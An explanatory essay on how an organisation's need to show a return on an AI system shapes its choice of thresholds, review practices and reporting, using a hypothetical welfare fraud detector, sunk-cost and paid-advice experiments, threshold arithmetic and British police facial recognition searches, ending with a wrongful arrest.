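# How the need to justify an AI system shapes the use of its outputs

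## From purchase to action: where the pressure enters

The pressure to justify an AI system is the need of an organisation, or of someone inside it, to show that the system's benefits cover its cost or meet a promise made for it. This pressure falls mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than on the vendor that builds or sells it. Much of it is ordinary accountability, since a public body that spends taxpayers' money on software ought to be able to say what came of it. But the deployer usually also decides how many people the system singles out, how carefully staff check its outputs and what counts as a success. Changing any of these can raise the reported return without improving the system.

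### A fraud detector's first year

In a hypothetical case, a benefits agency pays $2 million a year for a fraud detector, and the finance ministry wants a report on the return after twelve months. The software scores each of the agency's 100,000 annual claims from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a closer resemblance to past frauds. The agency picks a threshold, say 80, and the software flags every claim that scores above it. An official reviews each flagged claim before the agency takes any action, which can be dropping the matter, asking for documents, stopping the payment or demanding money back. At the end of the year, someone adds up the sums and reports a result.

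Suppose that 2,000 of the claims are fraudulent. That share, 2%, is the base rate. The detector flags 1,200 of the frauds and passes over the other 800, which are misses. It also flags 3% of the 98,000 honest claims, and those 2,940 flags are false positives. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 1,200 out of 4,140, or 29%. A detector that errs on only three honest claimants in a hundred still points at an honest person seven times out of ten, because honest claimants are so much more numerous. With b for the base rate, the general form for this detector is:

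precision = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.03(1 − b))

With the same software and threshold, precision rises to 45% at a base rate of 4% and falls to 9% at a base rate of 0.5%.

The agency won its funding with a business case, which compared the system's expected savings with its cost. It assumed a base rate of 4% and an average overpayment of $1,500, so the detector would find 2,400 frauds and recover $3.6 million. The true base rate is 2%, so the detector finds 1,200 frauds worth $1.8 million. That is $200,000 less than the licence fee, before the agency has paid any reviewers. The software has performed as the vendor described, but the agency overestimated how common fraud was among its claimants.

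In month ten, the manager could lower the threshold, which would catch more of the frauds but also many more honest claims. Shortening reviews would save wages but let more false positives through. The agency could also skip review and send a repayment demand after every flag. It would then demand $6.2 million, $4.4 million of it from people who owe nothing. If the annual report lists money demanded rather than money collected and kept after appeals, the detector appears to have returned three times its price. Such an entry is a booked saving, which is money the deployer records as saved whether or not the refusal or recovery behind it was correct. Reversals, which are decisions undone after claimants appeal or complain, may only arrive after the report has gone to the ministry.

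Some of these moves can be sensible. The threshold of 80 was partly a guess, and an agency that discovers how much its misses cost has a good reason to lower it. A quick review may be enough where the action is only a polite request for a payslip. So it matters a great deal whether the agency made the change because it learned something about claims or because a report was due in two months.

### Who asks for the return

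In the invented case, the finance ministry asks the agency to justify the system, and it can leave the agency little room in how it responds. If the ministry has already cut the expected $3.6 million from the agency's budget, the agency must make up any shortfall from elsewhere. An elected official who publicly announced the savings has a different stake, since even a quiet cancellation would be an admission of failure. In a company, the board that approved the spending plays the ministry's role. The manager who championed the purchase is closest to the system, and their standing may depend on it. Experiments on sunk costs are relevant to how such a manager weighs the next decision.

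Investors mostly cannot see how a company uses an AI system, so they rely on what executives choose to tell them. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors and analysts. Firms increasingly mentioned AI when they talked about productivity, although its effect was not clear in aggregate data. Their statements could still be true, since a firm can gain while the economy as a whole shows no effect, but talk of a return can spread well before anyone has measured one. In Peck (2026), *AI's anti-change agents*, executives said that most companies had bought AI tools for their workers without working out what to do next.

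### How many organisations can show one

Polls by consultancies are an unreliable guide to this. Even on the simpler question of who uses AI, estimates vary widely. The consultancy McKinsey put the figure at 88% of organisations in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey put it at 18% of businesses in December of that year. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, attribute the spread to differences in timing, wording, samples and respondents' incentives. They also note that paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups such as senior executives can attract impostors, by one estimate up to 80% of respondents. Their study used standing business panels in four countries, three of them run by central banks. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and do not pay them.

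Between November 2025 and January 2026, economists surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI. 89% of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. That average is less precise than it looks, because executives chose among broad bands to which the economists assigned values (2.5% for a small gain, 7.5% for a large one). The 89% figure does not depend on those values, though an executive whose firm had gained a few tenths of a per cent might well have chosen "no impact". The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the average gain they had reported.

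A second survey allows a check on executives' impressions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 750 American finance chiefs and other financial executives how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. The average answer was 1.8%. The researchers also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and headcount, then subtracted the percentage change in headcount from the percentage change in revenue. This gave a gain of 0.6%, a third of the executives' direct estimate. The median was zero on both measures.

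Baslandze and colleagues think the gap exists partly because revenue lags behind improvements in work and partly because sales figures do not capture some improvements in quality. The executives' revenue and headcount forecasts for 2026 fit this explanation, since they implied a gain of 1.8%, the same gain the executives had directly reported for 2025. But this is weak confirmation, because the forecasts came from the same people who reported the gain. Executives who overestimated the 2025 gain could have produced the same pattern.

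A later estimate is somewhat higher. According to Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) found that British firms estimated AI had added about 0.5% to productivity over three years. The figure from the same panel, which Yotzov and colleagues also used, had been below 0.3% at the turn of the year, so the return may be growing from a low start. For the United States, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged the effect on aggregate productivity small so far and noted that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

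Studies that use company accounts disagree. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, includes a study of European and American firms in which adoption raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. That is far above anything the executives reported. The gain came through capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software for each worker. Because firms have to pay for these, output per worker can rise by 4% while the return on the investment stays modest. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compared large listed American companies and found that those with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The comparison cannot show whether adoption affected revenue per employee, since less productive firms may have had more reason to adopt.

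Together, the surveys indicate that a typical company in 2025 or early 2026 would probably have struggled to show a return on AI in its accounts. They cover businesses, which most often used AI to generate text, and sales per employee would not capture a recovered welfare payment. The surveys also don't cover what companies did when they couldn't find a return.

Two findings suggest that many firms felt little pressure. Finance chiefs ranked cutting costs near the bottom of their motives for investing in AI, well below efficiency and better decisions, and the Richmond Fed (2025), which helps run that survey, reported that they did not expect measurable cost savings in 2026. The median firm planned to spend only $35,000 on AI that year. A company that spends so little, hoping for better decisions, has little to explain if its decisions don't improve. The pressure should be greatest when the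 system was expensive and its promised benefit was a sum of money, as with the agency's fraud detector.

### What happens to the number

Two generalisations describe what tends to happen when an organisation has to hit a figure. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. Later writers shortened this to the rule that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in versions of Campbell's law going back to 1969, that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it should monitor.

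The agency could run into both Goodhart's law and Campbell's law. In the first months, the number of flags partly reflects the amount of fraud, because nobody is trying to raise the number. Once the ministry judges the detector by that number, it reflects the manager's choice of threshold more than the amount of fraud, as Goodhart's law predicts. Campbell's law adds that the measure distorts the work. Investigators who must show many recoveries will pursue small overpayments that claimants repay without objecting, and leave the organised fraud that takes a year to prove. Both laws are reasons to check whether this happened in a particular office, but neither can establish that it did.

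### Four other causes of the same harm

A claimant may be wrongly accused simply because the detector is poor, without any pressure to justify the system. If its makers trained it on bad records, it will flag the wrong people from the first day, before anyone has asked about a return on the investment, and a test on past cases would reveal the errors. Pressure to justify the system enters later, if the agency sees the test results and keeps using the detector because it has already promised the savings.

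The government may instead have wanted to cut spending all along, in which case officials would have refused many of the same claims without the detector. Refusals that were already rising before the purchase, or that rose just as fast in offices without the software, would support this explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate because a government that wants cuts is also likely to write a business case that promises them.

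Reviewers can also trust a machine without thinking, which psychologists call automation bias. An official may accept the outputs of a system even if it was free and nobody needs it to show results. The resulting errors differ, because someone who defers to the software will accept a wrong clearance as readily as a wrong flag, whereas pressure to show savings pushes only towards refusal and recovery.

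The vendor may have promised far more than the product could do. An agency that believed the sales pitch and acted on bad flags in good faith was deceived, and the fault lies largely with the vendor. But the inflated promise usually becomes the savings figure in the agency's business case, and the manager who signed it then has to meet that figure. Once the agency learns of the shortfall, it is responsible for what it does next.

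### A test for causation

Real cases mix these causes, and bad outcomes alone cannot separate them. Four questions help to establish whether the need for a return had a part in what happened:

1. Was there a documented cost or promised return?
2. Was someone answerable for it?
3. Did a threshold, a review rule or an action change?
4. Do documents connect these?

For the agency, the $2 million contract and the business case settle the first question, and the manager's duty to report to the ministry settles the second. Almost any large purchase would pass both, so they show little on their own. Settling the third requires a comparison. If a setting changed, such as a threshold that dropped from 80 to 60 in month ten, the comparison is between decisions before and after the change. If the deployer built the system around the promised saving from the start, there may be no such change, and the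 comparison is with how officials handled such claims before the purchase. A change in how the agency counts its results harms nobody immediately, but a flattering count can keep a system running that the agency would have ended after an accurate one.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. An email in which someone asks for a lower threshold "to make the year-end number" would answer it, and minutes, a contract clause or sworn testimony might too. Timing is weaker evidence. A threshold that fell a month before the report was due looks suspicious, but the agency might have received new data on fraud that month. If the answer to the first three questions is yes but there is no evidence on the fourth, pressure to justify the system is only a plausible explanation. The lack of a document does not clear the agency, since managers seldom write down such a motive and outsiders rarely see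 the files until a court, an auditor or a parliamentary inquiry obtains them.

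## Why people rely more on what they have paid for

Company files seldom record why a manager kept a disappointing system, but an experimenter can vary the price someone has paid and hold everything else fixed. Psychologists have done this since the 1970s to study sunk costs, meaning money, time or effort that a person has already spent and cannot recover. Economics textbooks advise ignoring sunk costs. The benefits agency's first $2 million is gone whether or not it renews the fraud detector, so only the coming year's costs and benefits should count. Researchers use the term escalation of commitment for putting more into a course of action after learning that it is going badly.

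### Theatre tickets and failing divisions

The best-known field test of this effect is in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). The Ohio University Theater sold season tickets to its first 60 buyers at the normal price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, assigned at random. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had come as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays of the season, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This evidence is weak. The sample was small, the early difference was significant at the usual 5% level only because Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests, and the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

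Their questionnaires produced larger effects. Students imagined running an airline that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed putting $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed. Students who read the first version also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% against 34%. So a manager who has paid for a system may sincerely think better of it, rather than knowingly cover up a loss.

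But the two stories differ in more than the money already spent. In one, $1 million is enough to finish a plane, while in the other it has to cover a new plane from the start. Some of the willingness to finish may therefore have been sensible. Arkes and Blumer tried another version with $10 million to spend on a new plane, and again 10 of 60 students agreed, but they were deciding whether to spend ten times as much.

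Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested whether it matters who made the original choice. Business students played a finance executive who gave $10 million of development money to one of a company's two divisions, saw five years of results, and then divided a further $20 million between them. Other students saw the same history but were told that somebody else had made the first choice. On average, students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million, while the other groups gave the originally chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

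Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's story to 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of escalation. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but the replication left this step out, partly because writing down reasons also helps people remember the facts. A business case is a similar written justification, so the missing step may be the one that matters most in an organisation, but this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

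Other re-tests gave Staw's findings somewhat more support. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reported partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. Sleesman and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), found more escalation where people had sunk costs or had made the first decision themselves. But a meta-analysis inherits the biases of the studies it pools, and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

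The evidence is less clear when the stakes are real. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people honoured sunk costs in imagined scenarios but showed the opposite tendency in a behavioural task. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a clearly better one. They found that 23% kept the worse lottery, and that attachment to something they already owned explained only about a third of this. The tendency to honour sunk costs is probably real, but most people in that experiment took the swap.

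### Paying for advice

The output of an AI system is closer to advice than to a plane or a company division. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, asked people to date events in American history, then let them answer again after seeing another participant's estimate. The experiments measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

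Someone who first answers 1950, sees advice of 1970 and settles on 1960 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it fully. The advisers knew no more than the participants on average, so the best general policy was to settle halfway between the two answers, a weight of 0.5.

In one experiment, Gino let 73 students get free advice on 15 questions and buy advice on another 15 for $4. They gave free advice an average weight of 0.46 and paid advice 0.72. Nearly everyone took the free advice but only 56% bought the paid advice, so the difference might have arisen because the buyers were less sure of themselves. Gino therefore required 88 other people to receive both kinds and deducted the $4 from their earnings. They still gave paid advice more weight, 0.62 compared with 0.42 for free advice.

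In another experiment, a coin toss decided whether people who had already asked for advice had to pay for it. When the price was $1, those who paid gave the advice a weight of 0.51, compared with 0.38 for those who did not. When it was $2, the weights were 0.65 and 0.47. People's accuracy ratings for the advice did not predict how much they used it, so Gino favoured sunk cost over the idea that people take a high price as a sign of quality. The $4 fee was somewhat like a software licence, because participants paid once for a whole set of questions and then chose how far to follow the advice on each one.

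There is reason to be cautious about these results. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in four other papers, which Gino denies. The Many Co-Authors project, which collects information on the origin of the data in Gino's work, has an entry for the 2008 paper, *Living #136*. Gino, the paper's only author, has added no statement there. Gino describes two earlier studies by other researchers that also found that people used advice more after paying for it, but that advice came from experts, so participants had reason to think it was good.

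However, *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) describes an experiment in which 1,503 people could submit either their own score on a task or a high-scoring adviser's. They kept their own score about a quarter of the time when the adviser's was higher. They were also less likely to use advisers who earned relatively high pay. Ronayne and Sgroi attribute this to envy and sunk costs. An adviser's high pay is not a charge to the person advised, but people can also have sunk costs in their own work. An official who has spent an hour on a file, for example, may be reluctant to let an AI system's score overrule their conclusion.

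No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared how people use AI advice they paid for with how they use the same advice for free, so extending the paid-advice effect to AI is an inference. The closest research varies how much people can earn by being right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice, even when wrong, made people less willing to suspend judgement. Paying them for accuracy made them more cautious but left the effect of the AI advice largely intact. People may thus already rely on free AI output, in which case charging for it could increase their reliance less. Price may also be better evidence of quality for software than for a stranger's guess at a date, so some extra trust in an expensive system could be reasonable.

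### When it makes sense to carry on

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010), the economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued that rational people should often take past spending into account. It can help them judge a project's prospects and can affect their reputation, and it limits what else they can still afford to try.

A new system needs time before anyone can judge it. During the first year, the agency might learn which kinds of claim its detector gets wrong, which could make the second year more valuable. A deployer that cancelled every system after a poor start would never find out which ones would have improved.

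Stopping can also be expensive. Suppose the agency expects another $1.8 million in recoveries from a licence that costs $2 million, and cancelling would incur a $500,000 penalty. Before the cost of review, carrying on loses $200,000 and stopping loses $500,000. On these figures, the agency should carry on if review costs less than $300,000. This calculation leaves out last year's $2 million. It also leaves out the harm to the 2,940 honest claimants whom the detector flags each year, and counting that harm might well favour stopping.

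Concern for reputation may lead a manager to act in a way that is rational for them but bad for the organisation. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. Without an earlier investment, the ratings reversed. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, reported from experiments with 3,888 people that others trust those who escalate, and that this trust has some basis in escalators' behaviour. A manager who understands sunk costs may therefore still renew a contract because they expect colleagues to think less of someone who gives up.

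### Answerable for the result or for the method

The kind of accountability the manager faces may also matter. Under outcome accountability, superiors judge people by results, such as whether the detector recovered the promised $3.6 million. Under process accountability, they judge how people reached a decision, including what evidence the manager gathered before setting the threshold at 80.

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw tested ways to reduce escalation. Students made a marketing decision for a beer company, received bad news, and then made a second decision. Those who expected to be evaluated on their reasoning escalated less, while those held accountable for outcomes tended to escalate more. Making failure less threatening also reduced escalation, as did setting in advance a minimum result below which the policy would change.

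The agency could set such a minimum by stating in its business case that it will drop the detector if, after six months, fewer than a quarter of its flags have proved correct. The manager could inflate that share, for instance by counting doubtful cases as correct, so someone else would need to do the counting.

The experimental support for these remedies is weaker than it once looked. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) kept as close as they could to the original materials but did not reproduce the accountability effects, so they ran a second experiment with a stronger treatment. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure.

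Many scholars have preferred process accountability for broader reasons. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* cites studies in which answering for results made people less attentive and their thinking less complex. But de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability had an advantage in simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on another. Fraud review can be complex in this way, since a missing payslip means little if the claimant has just changed jobs. A ministry still has to ask about results, because a careful procedure can produce a useless system.

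### From one person to an organisation

In most of these experiments, one person pays, makes the decision and lives with the result, while in the agency different people do these things. The official who reviews the flags may never learn what the licence cost, so the paid-advice effect gives little reason to expect them to trust the flags more. The effect is more relevant to the manager, who sets the threshold and decides how much time officials get for review, but none of these experiments measured how people make those two choices.

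Sunk costs can influence even people who did not incur them. In a study by Arkes and Blumer, 64% of students said they would finish building a plane when the airline was somebody else's, compared with 85% of those who imagined being its president. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Olivola (2018) in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

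Professional experience, which most students lack, may matter too. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that an earlier failure affected later escalation. The effect differed between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too soon.

Field studies come closer to a deployer's situation, but have more trouble isolating a cause. Mark Keil's *Pulling the Plug* (1995) followed a computer company that worked for more than a decade on an expert system, an early form of AI, although its sales staff made little use of it. In a later survey of information systems auditors, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) estimated that 30% to 40% of software projects involved some escalation. The pull of being nearly finished best distinguished the projects that escalated from the rest, and this differs from a wish to justify money already spent. Organisations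 can also abandon systems they have paid for, as Amsterdam did with a welfare screening system.

If responsibility for the original choice matters in real organisations, decisions should change when the people who made it leave. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that California banks wrote off more bad loans after turnover in senior management. The new executives may have had no need to defend the loans. They may also have wanted to declare losses early in their tenure, when the losses would be blamed on their predecessors.

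## How the threshold for a flag is moved

The threshold is often the easiest thing to change for a manager who has to show a return. Improving the software takes months and hiring more investigators costs money, but lowering a threshold from 80 to 60 takes a minute and raises the number of flags the same day. Whether the new threshold is reasonable depends on how much good a correct flag does and how much harm a wrong one does.

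### When a case is worth flagging

Let p be the probability that a claim is improper, b the benefit of flagging an improper claim and c the harm of flagging a proper one. A flag then has an expected benefit of pb and an expected harm of (1 − p)c. The benefit is larger when

pb > (1 − p)c

and solving for p gives

p > c / (b + c)

If catching an improper claim does as much good as flagging a proper one does harm, the agency should flag a claim only when it is more likely than not to be improper. If the good is nine times the harm, a probability of 10% is enough. A low threshold can therefore be right even if most of the flags it produces are wrong. People accept smoke alarms that go off when toast burns for the same reason.

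Both b and c depend on what the agency does after the flag. Asking for a payslip does little harm to an honest claimant, while stopping a payment may leave them unable to pay the rent. An agency that uses the same score for both actions should have a separate threshold for each.

### When someone else bears the harm

Most of c falls on the claimant. The agency pays the staff who handle complaints, and sometimes compensation, but a missed rent payment and a month of worry do not appear in its accounts. If it counts only a share s of the harm, its rule becomes

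p > sc / (b + sc)

which gives a lower threshold whenever s is below 1. With b and c both at $1,000, the agency should flag claims above 50%. If it counts only a tenth of the harm, it will flag claims above 9%.

An agency could make this mistake even if the software were free and nobody expected a return. The pressure to justify a system makes the mistake harder to correct, because an agency that looks for the rest of the harm will find reasons to flag fewer people, and flagging fewer people makes the system harder to justify.

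### When mistakes count as savings

Now suppose that every flag leads to a refusal, and that the agency books the refused sum, g, as a saving. Claimants get a share a of the wrong refusals reversed. On average, a wrong flag then adds (1 − a)g to the booked savings. It also costs the agency some amount k in staff time and appeals. If

(1 − a)g > k

every further flag raises the reported return, whether or not the claim was improper. The rule for a sound threshold has vanished, since no probability is low enough to make a flag look like a bad idea. On paper, the agency would do best to refuse everyone. A contract that pays a firm for each refused claim can give the firm the same incentive.

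More reversals can raise the threshold again. Suppose a refusal is worth $1,000 to the agency. If claimants reverse 10% of wrong refusals, each wrong flag gains the agency $900 on average, so it loses money only if handling one costs more than that. If they reverse 60%, the average gain falls to $400. An agency that spends $450 handling each wrong flag then loses $50 on it, and should flag only claims for which the chance that refusal is correct exceeds 50/1,050, or about 5%. This is still far below the 50% threshold that would be right if a wrong refusal did $1,000 of harm.

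Another invented agency shows how large the effect can be. It receives 100,000 claims of $1,000 each, 1,000 of which are improper, and pays $2 million for software to find them. The scores of proper claims follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of improper claims follow the same curve with a mean of 1.5, so the two groups overlap heavily. Claimants reverse 10% of the wrong refusals, and handling them costs the agency nothing. Where t is the threshold and Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t,

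correct flags = 1,000 × [1 − Φ(t − 1.5)]

wrong flags = 99,000 × [1 − Φ(t)]

booked saving = $1,000 × (correct flags + 0.9 × wrong flags)

| Threshold | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Truly saved | Booked as saved | Booked result after the $2 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 159 | 615 | 21% | $0.16 million | $0.71 million | −$1.29 million |
| 2.0 | 309 | 2,252 | 12% | $0.31 million | $2.34 million | +$0.34 million |
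| 1.5 | 500 | 6,614 | 7% | $0.50 million | $6.45 million | +$4.45 million |

All the improper claims are worth $1 million, so even perfect software would cost more than it saved. Yet the agency's books show a profit from the software at any threshold below about 2.07. When the agency lowers the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5, its booked savings rise by $4.1 million, and 95% of the increase comes from claims it should have paid.

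To find the sound threshold, the agency needs the probability that a claim with a given score is improper. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a claim with score x are

e^(1.5x − 1.125) / 99

If a correct flag brings $1,000 of benefit and a wrong one does $1,000 of harm, a claim should be flagged only when the flag is at least as likely to be right as wrong, which requires a score of about 3.8. The agency would then flag 17 claims a year, 10 of them correctly. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, it would set the threshold at 2.3 and flag 1,343 claims a year, 218 of them correctly. Seventeen flags are a very poor return on $2 million, but the detector is weak and improper claims are rare.

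The formula also shows why precision is a poor guide to whether a threshold is too low. At a threshold of 2.0, 12% of the flags are correct, but the more obvious cases raise that average, and a claim that barely reaches the threshold has a 6% chance of being improper.

In this example, no one reviews a flag before the payment is refused. If careful officials caught nine in ten of the wrong flags before anyone lost a payment, the books would show a loss at all three thresholds in the table. A deployer can therefore defend a low threshold by pointing to its reviewers, as British police forces did when they asked for a low threshold.

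### A search through 19 million faces

Police forces across the United Kingdom share an intelligence system called the Police National Database (PND). It went live in 2011, and forces have been able to search it by face for more than a decade. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a phone, sends it to a trained operator. Software from Cognitec compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest, and scores each one for similarity. The operator sees the most similar faces and passes any convincing one to an investigator. Here, a flag is a possible match, and a false positive is a photograph of the wrong person.

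Police forces ran 3,360 of these searches in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026). The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, then upgraded the algorithm, and forces ran 85,000 searches in 2022. They ran more than 250,000 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

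In winter 2023, the Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. Its scientists reused a set of Metropolitan Police images from 2022 that had already been used to test another company's algorithm. The set combined pictures of 401 volunteers, from acting agencies and the police cadets, with about 180,000 real custody photographs, split about equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose photograph they had left out.

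With no threshold at all, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The difficulty comes when the suspect is not in the database. Some face is always the most similar, so without a threshold the software will offer the operator a stranger. A threshold allows the answer to be "nobody". The laboratory measured how often the software found the right person when there was one to find, and how often it returned a wrong person when there was not:

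| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

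Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds the right person in fewer than two extra searches per hundred, but makes wrong matches more than ten times as common. At 0.80, the rate of wrong matches was 0.1% for white women and nearly a hundred times that for Black women. Women had more wrong matches than men overall, and people under 42 had more than older people. At 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups.

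Raising the threshold protects people from being wrongly suspected, but a high threshold also creates an inequality, because the software misses people in some groups more often than in others. At 0.90, it made no wrong matches but found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

These groups describe the people in the search pictures, but a wrong match harms the person whose old custody photograph comes up as a possible suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated who would come up if the search pictures had the same mix of people as police arrests. Black women accounted for 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. In the laboratory's examples, the mix of people police search for could affect the outcome more than the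 algorithm's bias did.

### One month at a higher threshold

The public first saw these results in December 2025, but police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Journalists from Liberty Investigates and the Guardian had obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. After the chiefs learned of the bias, the NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it.

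The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a tactic that had once worked now gave them fewer "investigative leads". According to the documents, the change had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The NPCC reversed it the following month.

How much the police forces lost depends on how many of the missing matches showed the right person, but the two percentages include both right and wrong matches. Counting gunshot detector alerts as leads creates the same problem. The laboratory's results allow a rough estimate. If the higher threshold was 0.85 or 0.90, and real searches behaved like the test, a 14% match rate means that about 15% of the people police were looking for were in the database. No threshold can find the right person in more than that 15% of searches. At the lower threshold, 56% of searches returned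 a match, so at least 41% of all searches, or nearly three-quarters of those with a match, would have returned only wrong people.

Real searches differ from the test in picture quality and database size. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, while pictures from security cameras often aren't. A blurred picture of the right person gets a lower score, so the higher threshold probably removed more genuine matches than the test suggests. But the real database is about a hundred times larger than the test one, which creates many more chances of a wrong match. The laboratory noted that police might need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their pictures.

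Figures from Scotland suggest that useful results are rare. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches by Police Scotland, about 2%. Those searches covered a database of child abuse images as well as the PND, and the share could be different in England. Still, 2% is so far below 56% that most possible matches probably did not turn out to be positive.

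The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that, at the police setting, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. On the laboratory's images, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that the police use a threshold in that range.

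A more recent figure also suggests that the threshold is low. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by a company that sells face-comparison software, cites official inspectors as reporting 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. About 215,000 searches therefore showed an operator at least one person's photograph. So high a share would be hard to explain if the September 2024 threshold had been restored, though the count may include searches of other databases.

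### Why the police wanted the lower threshold

The forces' case fits the rule for a sound threshold. When police are looking for a rapist, b is very large because a miss may leave him free to attack someone else. If a trained operator and an investigator both look at the pictures and seek other evidence before anyone acts, a wrong match takes up only a few minutes of their time. If b is 50 times c, the police should look at any face with more than a 2% chance of being the right one.

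The government argued in its *Summary* that face search results are intelligence, and that officers must always look for corroboration before they act on them. The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that people were involved at every step. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches as of November 2025.

But this argument depends on the checks working. The software selects faces because they resemble the suspect's, so a wrong candidate can easily look right to a tired operator. A lower threshold also gives the operator more wrong candidates to reject. The person wrongly matched has the most to lose from a careless check. Pete Fussey, a researcher who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, objected that convenience was a weak reason for overriding fundamental rights. Fussey also pointed out that wrong matches use up police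 resources, so c is not zero even for the forces.

### What the checks let through

In January 2026, two officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been at work during the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes. Wilding recounts that Choudhury spent ten hours in a cell before anyone questioned him. When officers showed him the picture of the suspect, another South Asian man, they laughed at how little the two looked alike.

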